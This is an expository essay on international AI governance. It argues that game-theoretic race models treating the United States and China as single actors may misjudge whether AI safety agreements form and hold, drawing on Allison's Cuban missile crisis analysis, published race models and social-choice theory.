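# Why unitary actor race models may mispredict international AI safety cooperation

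## What does it mean to treat a state as one racer?

A race model is a formal or informal account of competition in which rivals choose between speed and safety, each fearing that the other will get ahead. Race models of artificial intelligence (AI) commonly have two players, the United States and China, and treat each as a unitary actor, meaning one decision-maker with consistent aims and full control over its parts. Researchers and officials use such models to judge whether the two countries could agree to limit dangerous AI development, and whether the agreement would last. But real states contain ministries, armed forces, legislatures, provinces and firms, each with its own aims, information and powers. Political scientists call this division fragmentation. A model that omits it may predict too much cooperation or too little.

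Suppose the American and Chinese presidents both want an agreement on AI safety. If each state is a single actor, they will sign and comply unless one of them did not really want the deal. But real presidents can fail to reach an agreement because their own officials cannot settle on a text or because a legislature rejects it. They can also sign an agreement that their agencies and firms then break.

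In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). After they met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is doubtful that both men want much more than this. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described Xi urging safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. We are therefore only assuming that both leaders want a deal, but this assumption isolates what can still go wrong once leaders agree.

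### From a hotline to a pause

Here, an AI safety agreement means any commitment between states to limit, test, report on or verify the development or use of AI. A modest example is the channel for AI incidents that accompanied the September dialogue (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*; CBS News, 2026). The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is more demanding because armed forces would have to act on it. Two states might also promise to test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) before release.

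A verified pause is among the more ambitious forms of cooperation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, and each would gather its own information on whether the other complied.

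These agreements differ in how many people must act to carry them out. A hotline needs a few officials to answer it and someone to tell them when an incident happens. A pause requires every laboratory and data centre able to break it to comply, willingly or not.

### Two games

Most of the logic of race models comes from two small games. In both, players A and B each choose to hold back or to race, without knowing what the other will do. Each cell below gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

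**Prisoner's dilemma (illustrative numbers)**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is a dominant strategy for A because it is better whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither raced. A promise to hold back doesn't change these payoffs, so neither side should believe it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* finds this structure in a familiar argument for building dangerous AI: we would like to stop, but if we don't build it, they will.

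The trust dilemma, or stag hunt, takes its other name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that AI competition between the two countries looks more like this than like a race. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar view of superintelligence by a darker route. A race would risk war, loss of control over the system and, in the American case, the end of liberal democracy at home, so a state that understood this would rather that nobody raced. Their numbers are these:

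**Trust dilemma**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by matching B's choice. If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The game has two Nash equilibria, meaning pairs of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. In one, both hold back, and in the other, both race.

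A's choice depends on the probability *p* it assigns to B holding back. Holding back earns A an average of 10*p*, while racing earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when 10*p* > 1 + *p*, or when *p* is above one ninth. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement. But the result depends on the size of the prize. If each 10 were 2.5 and the other payoffs stayed the same, *p* would have to exceed two thirds.

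Fragmentation enters through *p*. For a unitary actor, *p* is simply the chance that B's government chooses restraint. For a divided state it is that chance multiplied by the chance that B's agencies and firms then follow. Say that A is 90 per cent sure of the government's choice and 70 per cent sure of its grip. The product is 63 per cent, ample in the game with the large prize and too little in the game with the small one. In the second case A races against a government that it believes to be sincere. (The sum assumes that a breach by a firm hurts A as much as a breach by the state, which need not be so.)

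Formal models reach different conclusions even when the number of racers is fixed at two. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China that ends in mutual sabotage, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

### Whose race is it?

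Officials also use the race model, though without the tables. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect examples. The White House's AI Action Plan places the country "in a race to achieve global dominance", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said of military AI that "speed wins". Arbel and Tokson reply that AI competition has no finish line, and that knowledge leaks so readily that the leader's progress often helps the follower. They object to the word "race", but whether or not they are right, one can still ask if each side is a single racer.

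Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the existing race is among companies, most of them headquartered in the United States. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the largest of these firms promote the story of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. If this is right, part of what a modeller records as America's payoff from racing is the payoff of some American companies, and a table with one row per national choice cannot separate the two.

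### One blockade, three explanations

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) is the classic account of what the unitary actor assumption hides. Allison defined a unitary actor as having one set of goals, one set of perceived alternatives, and a single estimate of each alternative's consequences. He thought the assumption useful for many purposes. To show what it obscures, he gave three explanations of one episode, the American naval blockade of Cuba in October 1962, after the discovery of Soviet missiles there.

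In the rational actor explanation, the United States chose the blockade because it best served American aims. President John F. Kennedy's advisers weighed six courses: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, invasion, an air strike on the missiles, and a blockade. An air strike would kill Soviet troops and might bring retaliation against Berlin or Turkey. A blockade was firm without being an attack, and it left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Any clash would happen in the Caribbean, where the US Navy was strongest. This explanation is coherent without referring to anyone below the level of the nation.

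Large organizations work by standing routines, and leaders can choose only from what those organizations know how to do. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy at first wanted a "surgical" strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force, which already had contingency plans for dealing with Castro, offered an attack of as many as 500 sorties on airports and storage depots as well as missile sites. Its estimators had ruled out anything smaller because they considered the missiles "mobile". In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts established that moving and reassembling the missiles took six days, which made the limited strike an option again, but the blockade was already in force.

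Allison suspected a similar gap between order and action at sea. Kennedy ordered the Navy to move its blockade line closer to Cuba to give Moscow more time, and according to published accounts, the Navy obeyed. But Allison calculated, from the position where a destroyer's crew boarded a freighter, that the ships had stayed on their original arc, 500 miles out. He admitted that such a reconstruction was somewhat speculative, so it is better evidence that an order like this can go unexecuted than that this one did.

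**Bargaining among officials.** Senior officials did not see the same problem. The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw a chance to get rid of Castro. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, argued at first that the missiles made little strategic difference, but he backed the blockade as a fallback when it became clear that the president wanted a strong response. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, did not want him to order a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor. Theodore Sorensen, the president's counsel, joined them, and the three were the advisers the president trusted most. Allison held that who supported the air strike mattered more than their arguments. The Air Force's mistaken estimate also strengthened the case for the blockade.

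Each explanation suggests a different question about a rival's next step: what would the country gain, what are its organizations already doing, and who inside the government would have to win the argument? Allison also applied this approach to arms control. In the 1960s, Americans wondered why Moscow would build missile defences while its relations with Washington were improving. Allison answered that there might be no single purpose. A Soviet military organization, the PVO, had the budget for such systems and was used to building them, and talks on limiting them would succeed only if Soviet leaders interfered with its work. Historians have challenged parts of Allison's analysis. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that even the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book does not explain the missile crisis. This criticism does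 more damage to the details of Allison's account of the blockade than to the three questions.

### Where division can matter

Internal division can affect an agreement at three stages. The first is forming a position, when officials decide what the government will ask for and what it could concede. Whoever supplies the facts at this stage has great influence, as the Air Force did in 1962. The second is approval by the bodies that must consent to the deal, such as a legislature, a party leadership or a ministry with a right to object. The third is carrying out the deal, when soldiers, regulators and engineers have to change their daily work.

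Success at one stage can cause trouble at a later one. Allison observed that leaders build consensus by keeping a decision vague, so that different people can agree to slightly different things for different reasons. That vagueness also lets people who are unenthusiastic about the decision delay it, and people who oppose it undermine it. The Shenzhen formula, as Bessent reported it, is vague in this way. Hardly anyone would object to human involvement in military decisions that use AI, but an officer could claim to follow the rule by approving a list of targets he had no time to read.

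### Four origins of a breach

Suppose two states promise to declare every training run above a certain size, and one then detects an undeclared run on the other's territory. The breach is *ordered* if the second state's leaders commanded it, *tolerated* if they knew of it and allowed it, *unseen* if they did not know of it, and *beyond capacity* if they could not prevent it.

| Origin | The leaders' part in it | What might prevent a repeat |
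|---|---|---|
| Ordered | They commanded it | Penalties, or terms that the leaders prefer to cheating |
| Tolerated | They knew and allowed it | A higher price for looking away |
| Unseen | They did not know | Inspection and duties to report inside the state |
| Beyond capacity | They could not prevent it | Stronger domestic controls, or a narrower promise |

A unitary actor model treats every breach of an agreement as one that leaders ordered, because anything a part of the state does counts as the state's choice. The model therefore implies that the remedy is deterrence. But threatening leaders cannot deter an act they don't know about, except by pushing them to look harder for such acts, and retaliation may end an agreement that both governments were trying to keep.

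A state harmed by a breach usually cannot tell whether the other government ordered it. In early September 1962, weeks before the blockade of Cuba, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia for nine minutes. From the ground, a lost pilot looks much like a reconnaissance mission. AI may make such cases harder to judge. An essay published by Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that others may mistake an AI system's failure for a deliberate act, and that the speed of these systems leaves less time to find out. Governments also have a motive to misreport. A government that ordered a breach will want to blame a rogue laboratory, and one that really has a rogue laboratory may let others think it ordered the breach rather than look weak.

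The boundaries between these categories are also unclear. Leaders can arrange not to know, which makes an unseen breach hard to tell from a tolerated one. Tolerance can be hard to tell from incapacity too, because stopping a breach may take great effort. Allison quotes Franklin Roosevelt comparing changing anything in the Navy to punching a feather bed until you are exhausted and finding it just as it was before. A president in that position could probably stop any one breach if he set aside enough other business. Whether his failure to do so counts as tolerance or incapacity depends on how much effort a treaty partner can fairly expect of him.

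## What do race models say about AI agreements?

A two-by-two table starts with assumed payoffs. Larger race models calculate payoffs from quantities such as the winner's prize, the chance of a catastrophe and the time a rival needs to catch up, so they can show when an agreement would hold. Their results differ widely, even though the players are the same two rational states. Some models end in a race that fear of disaster cannot stop, others in a moratorium that both states choose freely, and a recent one in an agreement that lasts about a year and a half.

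### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model that later writers treat as a foundation. In it, *n* teams, rather than states, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *k* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *k* − *s* finishes first, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

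A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/*μ*, where *μ* measures how much skill matters. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to the team, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. But with *n* teams, it would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases the cut adds *d* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. Teams are therefore more careful when skill matters more, and less careful when there are more teams or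 more enmity between them.

Armstrong and colleagues then solved the game for teams that know their own capability, and again for teams that know everyone's. With enmity at its maximum and *μ* = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 60% | 67% | 67% |

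Knowing rivals' capabilities can increase risk because a leader that sees a close rival has a reason to cut corners on safety. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, *e*. A leader only 0.1 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) therefore accepts a 90 per cent chance of disaster. Risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. When both enmity and *μ* are low, however, public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

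By this logic, a treaty under which states report their progress but do not limit it could do harm. The result is not evidence against inspections that check a limit, because the teams in the model cannot commit to one. Armstrong and colleagues favoured building trust, merging projects, and agreements that would let teams move away from the equilibrium.

Later writers applied the model to countries instead of teams. A report from RAND, an American research organisation, summarises it as a study of "countries' strategic choices". Treating each country as one team does not change the algebra, but a country with three laboratories has three safety levels, and the model gives each laboratory the same enmity towards domestic competitors as towards foreign ones.

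### When fear of catastrophe helps

That RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), presents its own model, in which two countries race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. Exactly one country gets there first, which is worth *V* more than coming second. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability *x*, which is below a half. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost *C* for the added risk of catastrophe.

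Against a cautious rival, a country that accelerates raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. Its gain is (0.5 − *x*)*V*, and its loss from catastrophe is *C*. If the gain is larger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and a promise of restraint is worthless. If the loss is larger, the game is a trust dilemma, and mutual restraint is stable once both sides expect it. For example, if *V* = 8 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 2, so the countries race when *C* is 1, and an agreement is possible when *C* is 3.

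Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI. Cooperation can then survive even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and that, until it arrives, countries gain more from steady development than from rushing. As AGI gets closer, those earlier gains count for less and the prize for building it counts for more, so the agreement weakens when it would matter most.

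*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that a worse catastrophe does not restrain anyone once a race has begun. In the RAND model, too, a country whose rival is accelerating bears *C* whether or not it accelerates, so *C* does not affect its choice. In Tan's model, two sides decide when to deploy AGI, and the same effect creates a "suicide region" in which both deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. An agreement could still help if it made the winner share enough of its gains that neither side needed to come first.

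In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the prisoner's dilemma they find in arguments for racing and turn it into a trust dilemma by revising its payoffs one argument at a time. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because haste increases many separate dangers, including nuclear instability. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a narrow lead may not let the winner dominate anyone, and a rival can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect what states could gain by cooperating on safety.

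They ask readers to trust only the order of these numbers, not their size, and they take no position on a state that is certain its rival will race, a situation close to Tan's case. Katzke and Futerman reach the same kind of game while granting the decisive military advantage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt. The RAND researcher Root, whose first game ends in sabotage, also finds that cumulative risks could make cooperation possible. So the assumption that states are unitary does not by itself favour racing or restraint. The result depends mostly on the payoffs, which nobody has measured.

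### A model that predicts a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for everyone, while a pausing state that wins does so safely. The figure is a judgement drawn from surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on this scale. Four quantities decide what each state does:

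- The capability gap, Δ, is the lead of the stronger state, the frontrunner, over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, takes the value of a safe win as its unit, so *C* = 2 means that catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, measures how little a given lead guarantees.

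When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/*σ*)), which is one half when there is no gap. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(*b*), where *b* = 0.15/*σ*. Comparing expected payoffs gives two thresholds. The frontrunner answers a pause with a pause if

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − exp(−*b*))(1 − *P*) − 1,

and it pauses even against a racing rival if

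*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(exp(*b*) − 1)(1 − *P*) − 1.

The laggard's thresholds have *P* in place of 1 − *P*. For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with *σ* = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state does best by matching the other, and above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling *σ* lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state unsure of winning has less reason to take the risk.

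A capability gap adds a fourth possibility. If the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning and *C* is 2, it pauses regardless, while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

| "World" | Stable outcome | Typical conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe looks far worse than losing |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Catastrophe looks bad enough to make each match the other |
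| Subversion | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Wide gap, moderate fear of catastrophe |
| Preemption | Both race | Near-equal rivals, little fear of catastrophe |

Two selfish states can therefore reach a moratorium without goodwill. Tan's cancellation does not arise here because a state that pauses may still win, and if it does, no catastrophe follows. In the RAND model, by contrast, one reckless country causes the full harm to both, whoever finishes first. Much of the disagreement about whether fear can stop a race comes from different assumptions about how much one side's caution reduces the danger when the other side is careless.

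The pause in this model is also more attractive than a treaty banning superintelligence would be. One of the two states still ends up with superintelligence, safely, and each state has the same odds of getting it as in a mutual race.

States act on the danger they perceive, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that the perceived value of *C* is rising. Its evidence includes a March 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. But researchers, voters and officials may each have a different *C*, while the model allows each state only one. The polls are also of Americans, and a moratorium would depend just as much on how the Chinese government perceives the danger.

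### An agreement that runs out of time

A pause that suits both states when they sign it may not suit them later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first but slows as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

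The follower may attempt a breakout, a secret or sudden advance beyond the agreed limit. The leader's response window is the time it has to act before the breakout becomes decisive. This window is 12 months at the start of a mutual pause. During the pause, neither country's models improve, but both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a breakout that starts later goes faster.

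States can protect themselves by monitoring each other. Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make during a breakout, and subtracts 27*m* from each country's payoff. In the example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country before that subtraction, and an open race is worth 1.0. A successful breakout is worth 3.2 to the cheat and 0.6 to the country that keeps waiting. If inspectors catch the breakout in time, the other country restarts its own programme, because racing gives it 1.0 instead of 0.6, and the cheat also gets 1.0.

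Monitoring must be strong enough to deter cheating. If its strength is *m*, a cheat escapes detection over a window of *w* months with probability exp(−*mw*). Complying is then at least as good as cheating if 2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 exp(−*mw*), which requires *mw* ≥ 0.383. Monitoring must also be light enough for both countries to accept. Restraint gains each country 1.5 over an open race, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

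| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed | Would both pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

Voluntary cooperation ends at month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months, even though neither country has moved ahead. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. It does not break down then, but the game no longer applies because too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a follower to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree. A two-month delay between a finding and the leader's restart, whatever its cause inside the government, moves the end of cooperation from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

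Gan wrote partly to test Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. Five years is long on the model's timescale, which is shorter when the rivals are similar. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement at the original monitoring cost. If both countries promised to do the same safety research, cooperation would be safer, and the limit would move from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

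The dates are less reliable than their precision suggests. Gan chose the national payoffs for illustration and reports that there is no evidence for setting two of the main ones, the values of survival and of strategic control. The example also uses lower risks of catastrophe than the scenario on which the model is based, where a race ends in disaster 80 per cent of the time. With that scenario's risks, an agreement is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond to a breakout is not credible. The game also treats a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the paused leader, but in Gan's own simulation the leader can restart on schedule and still reach the final milestone first.

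At the lowest level of monitoring that deters a breakout, inspectors would catch only 32 per cent of breakouts in time. That is enough to deter a government that weighs its payoffs, but it is weak protection against a laboratory that breaks the limit without the government's knowledge, because the game leaves out the laboratory's gains and losses. Catching nine in ten of these laboratory breakouts, even at the start of the pause, would take an *m* of about 0.19, more than three times what either government would pay for.

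### What the models hold fixed inside a state

The two-state models differ about risks, prizes and timing, but they share a picture of what happens inside each country:

- The gains and losses of racing belong to the country as a whole, so no ministry or firm profits from a race that harms the nation.
- Each country has one estimate of the danger and one set of priorities. Katzke and Futerman, for example, assume rational states that put survival first.
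- A country accepts a deal in a single act. The follower in Gan's game agrees if the deal is at least as good as the race, and no legislature or army can object.
- Firms do what the government decides. Abraham and colleagues set aside the tactics of firms and assume that "countries guide these choices".
- A government knows what its own laboratories are doing, so a secret advance is secret only from the rival.
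- The government that signs has the same aims as the one that must comply. Yet a 36-month pause that began in the second year of an American presidency would run past the next election.

Several of the modellers acknowledge this. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* does so most directly, listing among its limitations that nations are not really rational actors, because policy comes out of "nested games" among many people inside them. For example, in the American electoral cycle, a party that wants to keep power may favour short-term policies that work against the country's long-term interest. The paper leaves such games to later research and warns that extra detail can make a model harder to understand and narrower in its use.

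Abraham and colleagues recognise overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, and propose adding private firms as players. Gan notes that the agreement game does not solve jointly for the behaviour of governments and their domestic laboratories, and covers competition among those laboratories in a separate paper. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum touch on the problem when they discuss deterrence by threats of sabotage, warning, in a phrase associated with the Cuban missile crisis, that there is always someone "who doesn't get the word".

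None of the models works out whether treating a country as a single actor makes agreements look more or less stable than they are, and their formulas allow for either. Suppose that a country's agencies and firms obstruct an order to accelerate as readily as an order to hold back. In the RAND model, deciding to race then improves the country's chance of winning by less, so the gain from racing, (0.5 − *x*)*V*, shrinks. A prisoner's dilemma may then turn into a game in which an agreement is stable. In Gan's model, the same obstruction delays the restart after a breakout, and the agreement ends months earlier.

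## When is it safe to treat a state as a single actor?

Every government contains people who disagree, so disagreement alone does not make the unitary actor assumption wrong. The assumption is safe for a particular question if a fuller account of the state would give the same answer. International relations scholars have long used shortcuts of this kind. Verba observed in *Assumptions of Rationality and Non-Rationality in Models of the International System* that all action between states is ultimately the action of individuals. But individual attitudes and behaviour do not adequately explain that action, and models usually take nation-states as their main actors.

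### The case for simplifying

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) treats states as unitary actors that want at least to survive, and compares them to firms in a market. An economist can predict that a firm will respond to a competitor's price cut without knowing about the firm's internal disputes, because firms that fail to respond tend to go out of business. States have no world government to protect them, and rivals take advantage of those that fall behind. Waltz expected this pressure to make very different governments behave alike. He also argued that a theory should be judged by how well it explains and predicts, rather than by how realistic its assumptions are.

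James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) offers another defence of treating states as single actors. Both sides lose something by fighting, so two rational states should both prefer some settlement to war. Fearon found that they might fight anyway because each may hide its true strength to get better terms, or may doubt that the other will keep the bargain later. By leaving out domestic politics, he could show that these problems arise even between unified states. Race models can be useful in the same way. If two unified states could not sustain a pause in AI development, then a government's poor control of its ministries cannot be the only obstacle to a pause.

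It may also be safe to treat a state as a single actor when one leader dominates it. A leader who can appoint, dismiss and overrule everyone else can impose a single set of priorities on the state. Because power in China is concentrated under Xi Jinping, it is tempting to apply this argument there.

The first two arguments have weaknesses when applied to AI. Economists have seen many companies respond to price cuts, but nobody has seen the United States and China keep or break a pause on frontier AI, so there is no record of successful predictions yet to justify the unrealistic assumption that a state is a single actor. An external threat may also unite a state behind racing more than behind restraint. If fear of China keeps American agencies following a common policy, an agreement that reduces that fear also weakens the unity that the model assumes.

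### How three bodies can act as one

The political scientist Christopher Achen asked this question in the title of a paper, *When Is a State with Bureaucratic Politics Representable as a Unitary Rational Actor?* A state is "representable" in this way if a single rational decision-maker could have made its choices, even if no single person made them.

It is safe to treat a state as a single actor if the bodies within its government each score every option and the government chooses the option with the highest total. For example, three bodies might score racing (R), shared testing of AI models with the rival (T) and a pause (P).

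| | R | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Diplomats | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Security | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total, equal weights** | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| **Total, security counted twice** | 16 | 17 | 26 |

With equal weights, the state ranks T first, P second and R last. If one option disappears, the state still ranks the other two in the same order. It also handles risk consistently if the three bodies agree on the probabilities, because averaging their expected scores gives the same result as calculating the expected value of their average scores. A foreign government watching this state could not tell it from a single actor with the scores in the "equal weights" row.

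However, each body's weight in the decision must stay fixed. If a spy scandal makes the security agencies twice as influential, the state switches from testing to a pause, even though none of the three bodies has changed its position. A foreign observer who still treated the state as a single actor would look for a change in national aims that hadn't happened.

The single-actor assumption fails more subtly when groups within a state hold different beliefs. Suppose industry puts the chance of a catastrophe from racing at 1 per cent and the security agencies put it at 20 per cent. The government can still add up their scores, but its choice doesn't reflect a single national estimate of the danger. An alarming test result might sharply raise industry's estimate but leave the security agencies' estimate unchanged, so a model with one estimate per country would misjudge the effect. Brehm and Gates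 (2015), in *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad*, describe a similar drawback in research on public agencies, where treating an agency as a whole helps to explain its overall performance but hides its internal conflicts.

### When majorities go in circles

Governments rarely add up scores. If the same three bodies decide by majority vote, only the order of their preferences matters:

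- Industry prefers R to T, and T to P.
- Diplomats prefer T to P, and P to R.
- Security prefers P to R, and R to T. It fears that shared testing would expose secrets without slowing the rival.

Industry and security prefer racing to testing, industry and the diplomats prefer testing to a pause, and the diplomats and security prefer a pause to racing. The state therefore has no consistent ranking, even though each body does. Whatever the state chooses, two of the three bodies would prefer the same alternative.

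Someone who controls the agenda can end the circling. A chair might put two options to a vote and then set the winner against the third. If members vote for the option they prefer in each round, whichever option the chair holds back wins:

| First vote | Winner | Final vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| T against P | T | T against R | R |
| R against T | R | R against P | P |
| P against R | P | P against T | T |

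Members who look ahead can upset this plan. In the first row, the diplomats can see that T would lose to R in the final vote, so they vote for P, which then beats R. But the chair can still get far-sighted members to choose R by holding T back for the final vote instead. So if a chair always controls the order of the votes and always wants the same thing, the state will consistently act on the chair's preferences.

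A fixed routine does not have this effect. If the government always follows the first row and members vote as they prefer, it chooses racing (R) from the three options. If the rival refuses shared testing, only racing and a pause (P) remain, and the government chooses the pause. A single rational actor that preferred racing would not switch to a pause just because a third option is no longer available.

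*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) points out that an organisation's structure can work like a legislature's agenda, even if ministries hold no formal votes, because it determines who compares which proposals. For example, if one department handles both testing and a pause, it may send only its preferred option to the leadership, which then compares that option with racing. Moving one of the two proposals to another department could change the outcome even if nobody's preferences change.

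A leader who is a veto player, a person or body that must consent to any policy change, also removes the cycle. If a change needs both a majority and the president's consent, a president who prefers T to P and P to R will accept a move from R to P and another from P to T, but will block a return to R. Policy cannot cycle because each change must be to an option the president prefers to the current one.

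But the president may not get what he wants. A president who inherits a race and ranks shared testing first, racing second and a pause last cannot move to testing, because a majority prefers racing to testing. He blocks a pause himself. The state therefore keeps racing, and a foreign government that knew only the state's behaviour would conclude that the president wanted to race. Such blocks also shape the win-set, which is the set of international deals that every domestic body with the power to block a deal would accept.

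### What Arrow proved

A cleverer voting rule cannot remove the problem entirely. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. He set four conditions that seem modest:

1. The rule works whatever rankings people hold.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
3. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
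4. No individual's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. A state with an all-powerful leader avoids the problem by breaking the fourth. The government that adds up scores avoids it by using the strength of preferences, which rankings leave out. But it has to learn how strongly each body cares, and each body has a reason to exaggerate.

Arrow's theorem does not imply that governments usually have cyclic preferences. Three bodies can rank three options in 216 combinations, and only 12 of them, about 6 per cent, produce a majority cycle. Real preferences are not random, and many follow a single scale. Racing, testing and a pause run from least to most restraint, and if every body preferred options closer to its favourite on that scale, there would be no cycle. In the example, security would then rank the options P, T, R, and testing would beat both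 alternatives by two votes to one. The cycle appears because security cares about secrecy as well as restraint. Cycles are therefore most likely when an agreement covers several issues, such as inspections, chip exports and military AI.

### Were presidents ever so weak?

Even if a government could in theory cycle among policies without settling on one, its leader may prevent this in practice. Krasner (1972) made this objection to Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*. An American president chooses most of the important officials, decides whom to listen to, influences agencies' budgets and can dismiss people who disagree too much. Treating him as one player among many therefore understates his power and gives him an excuse for bad decisions.

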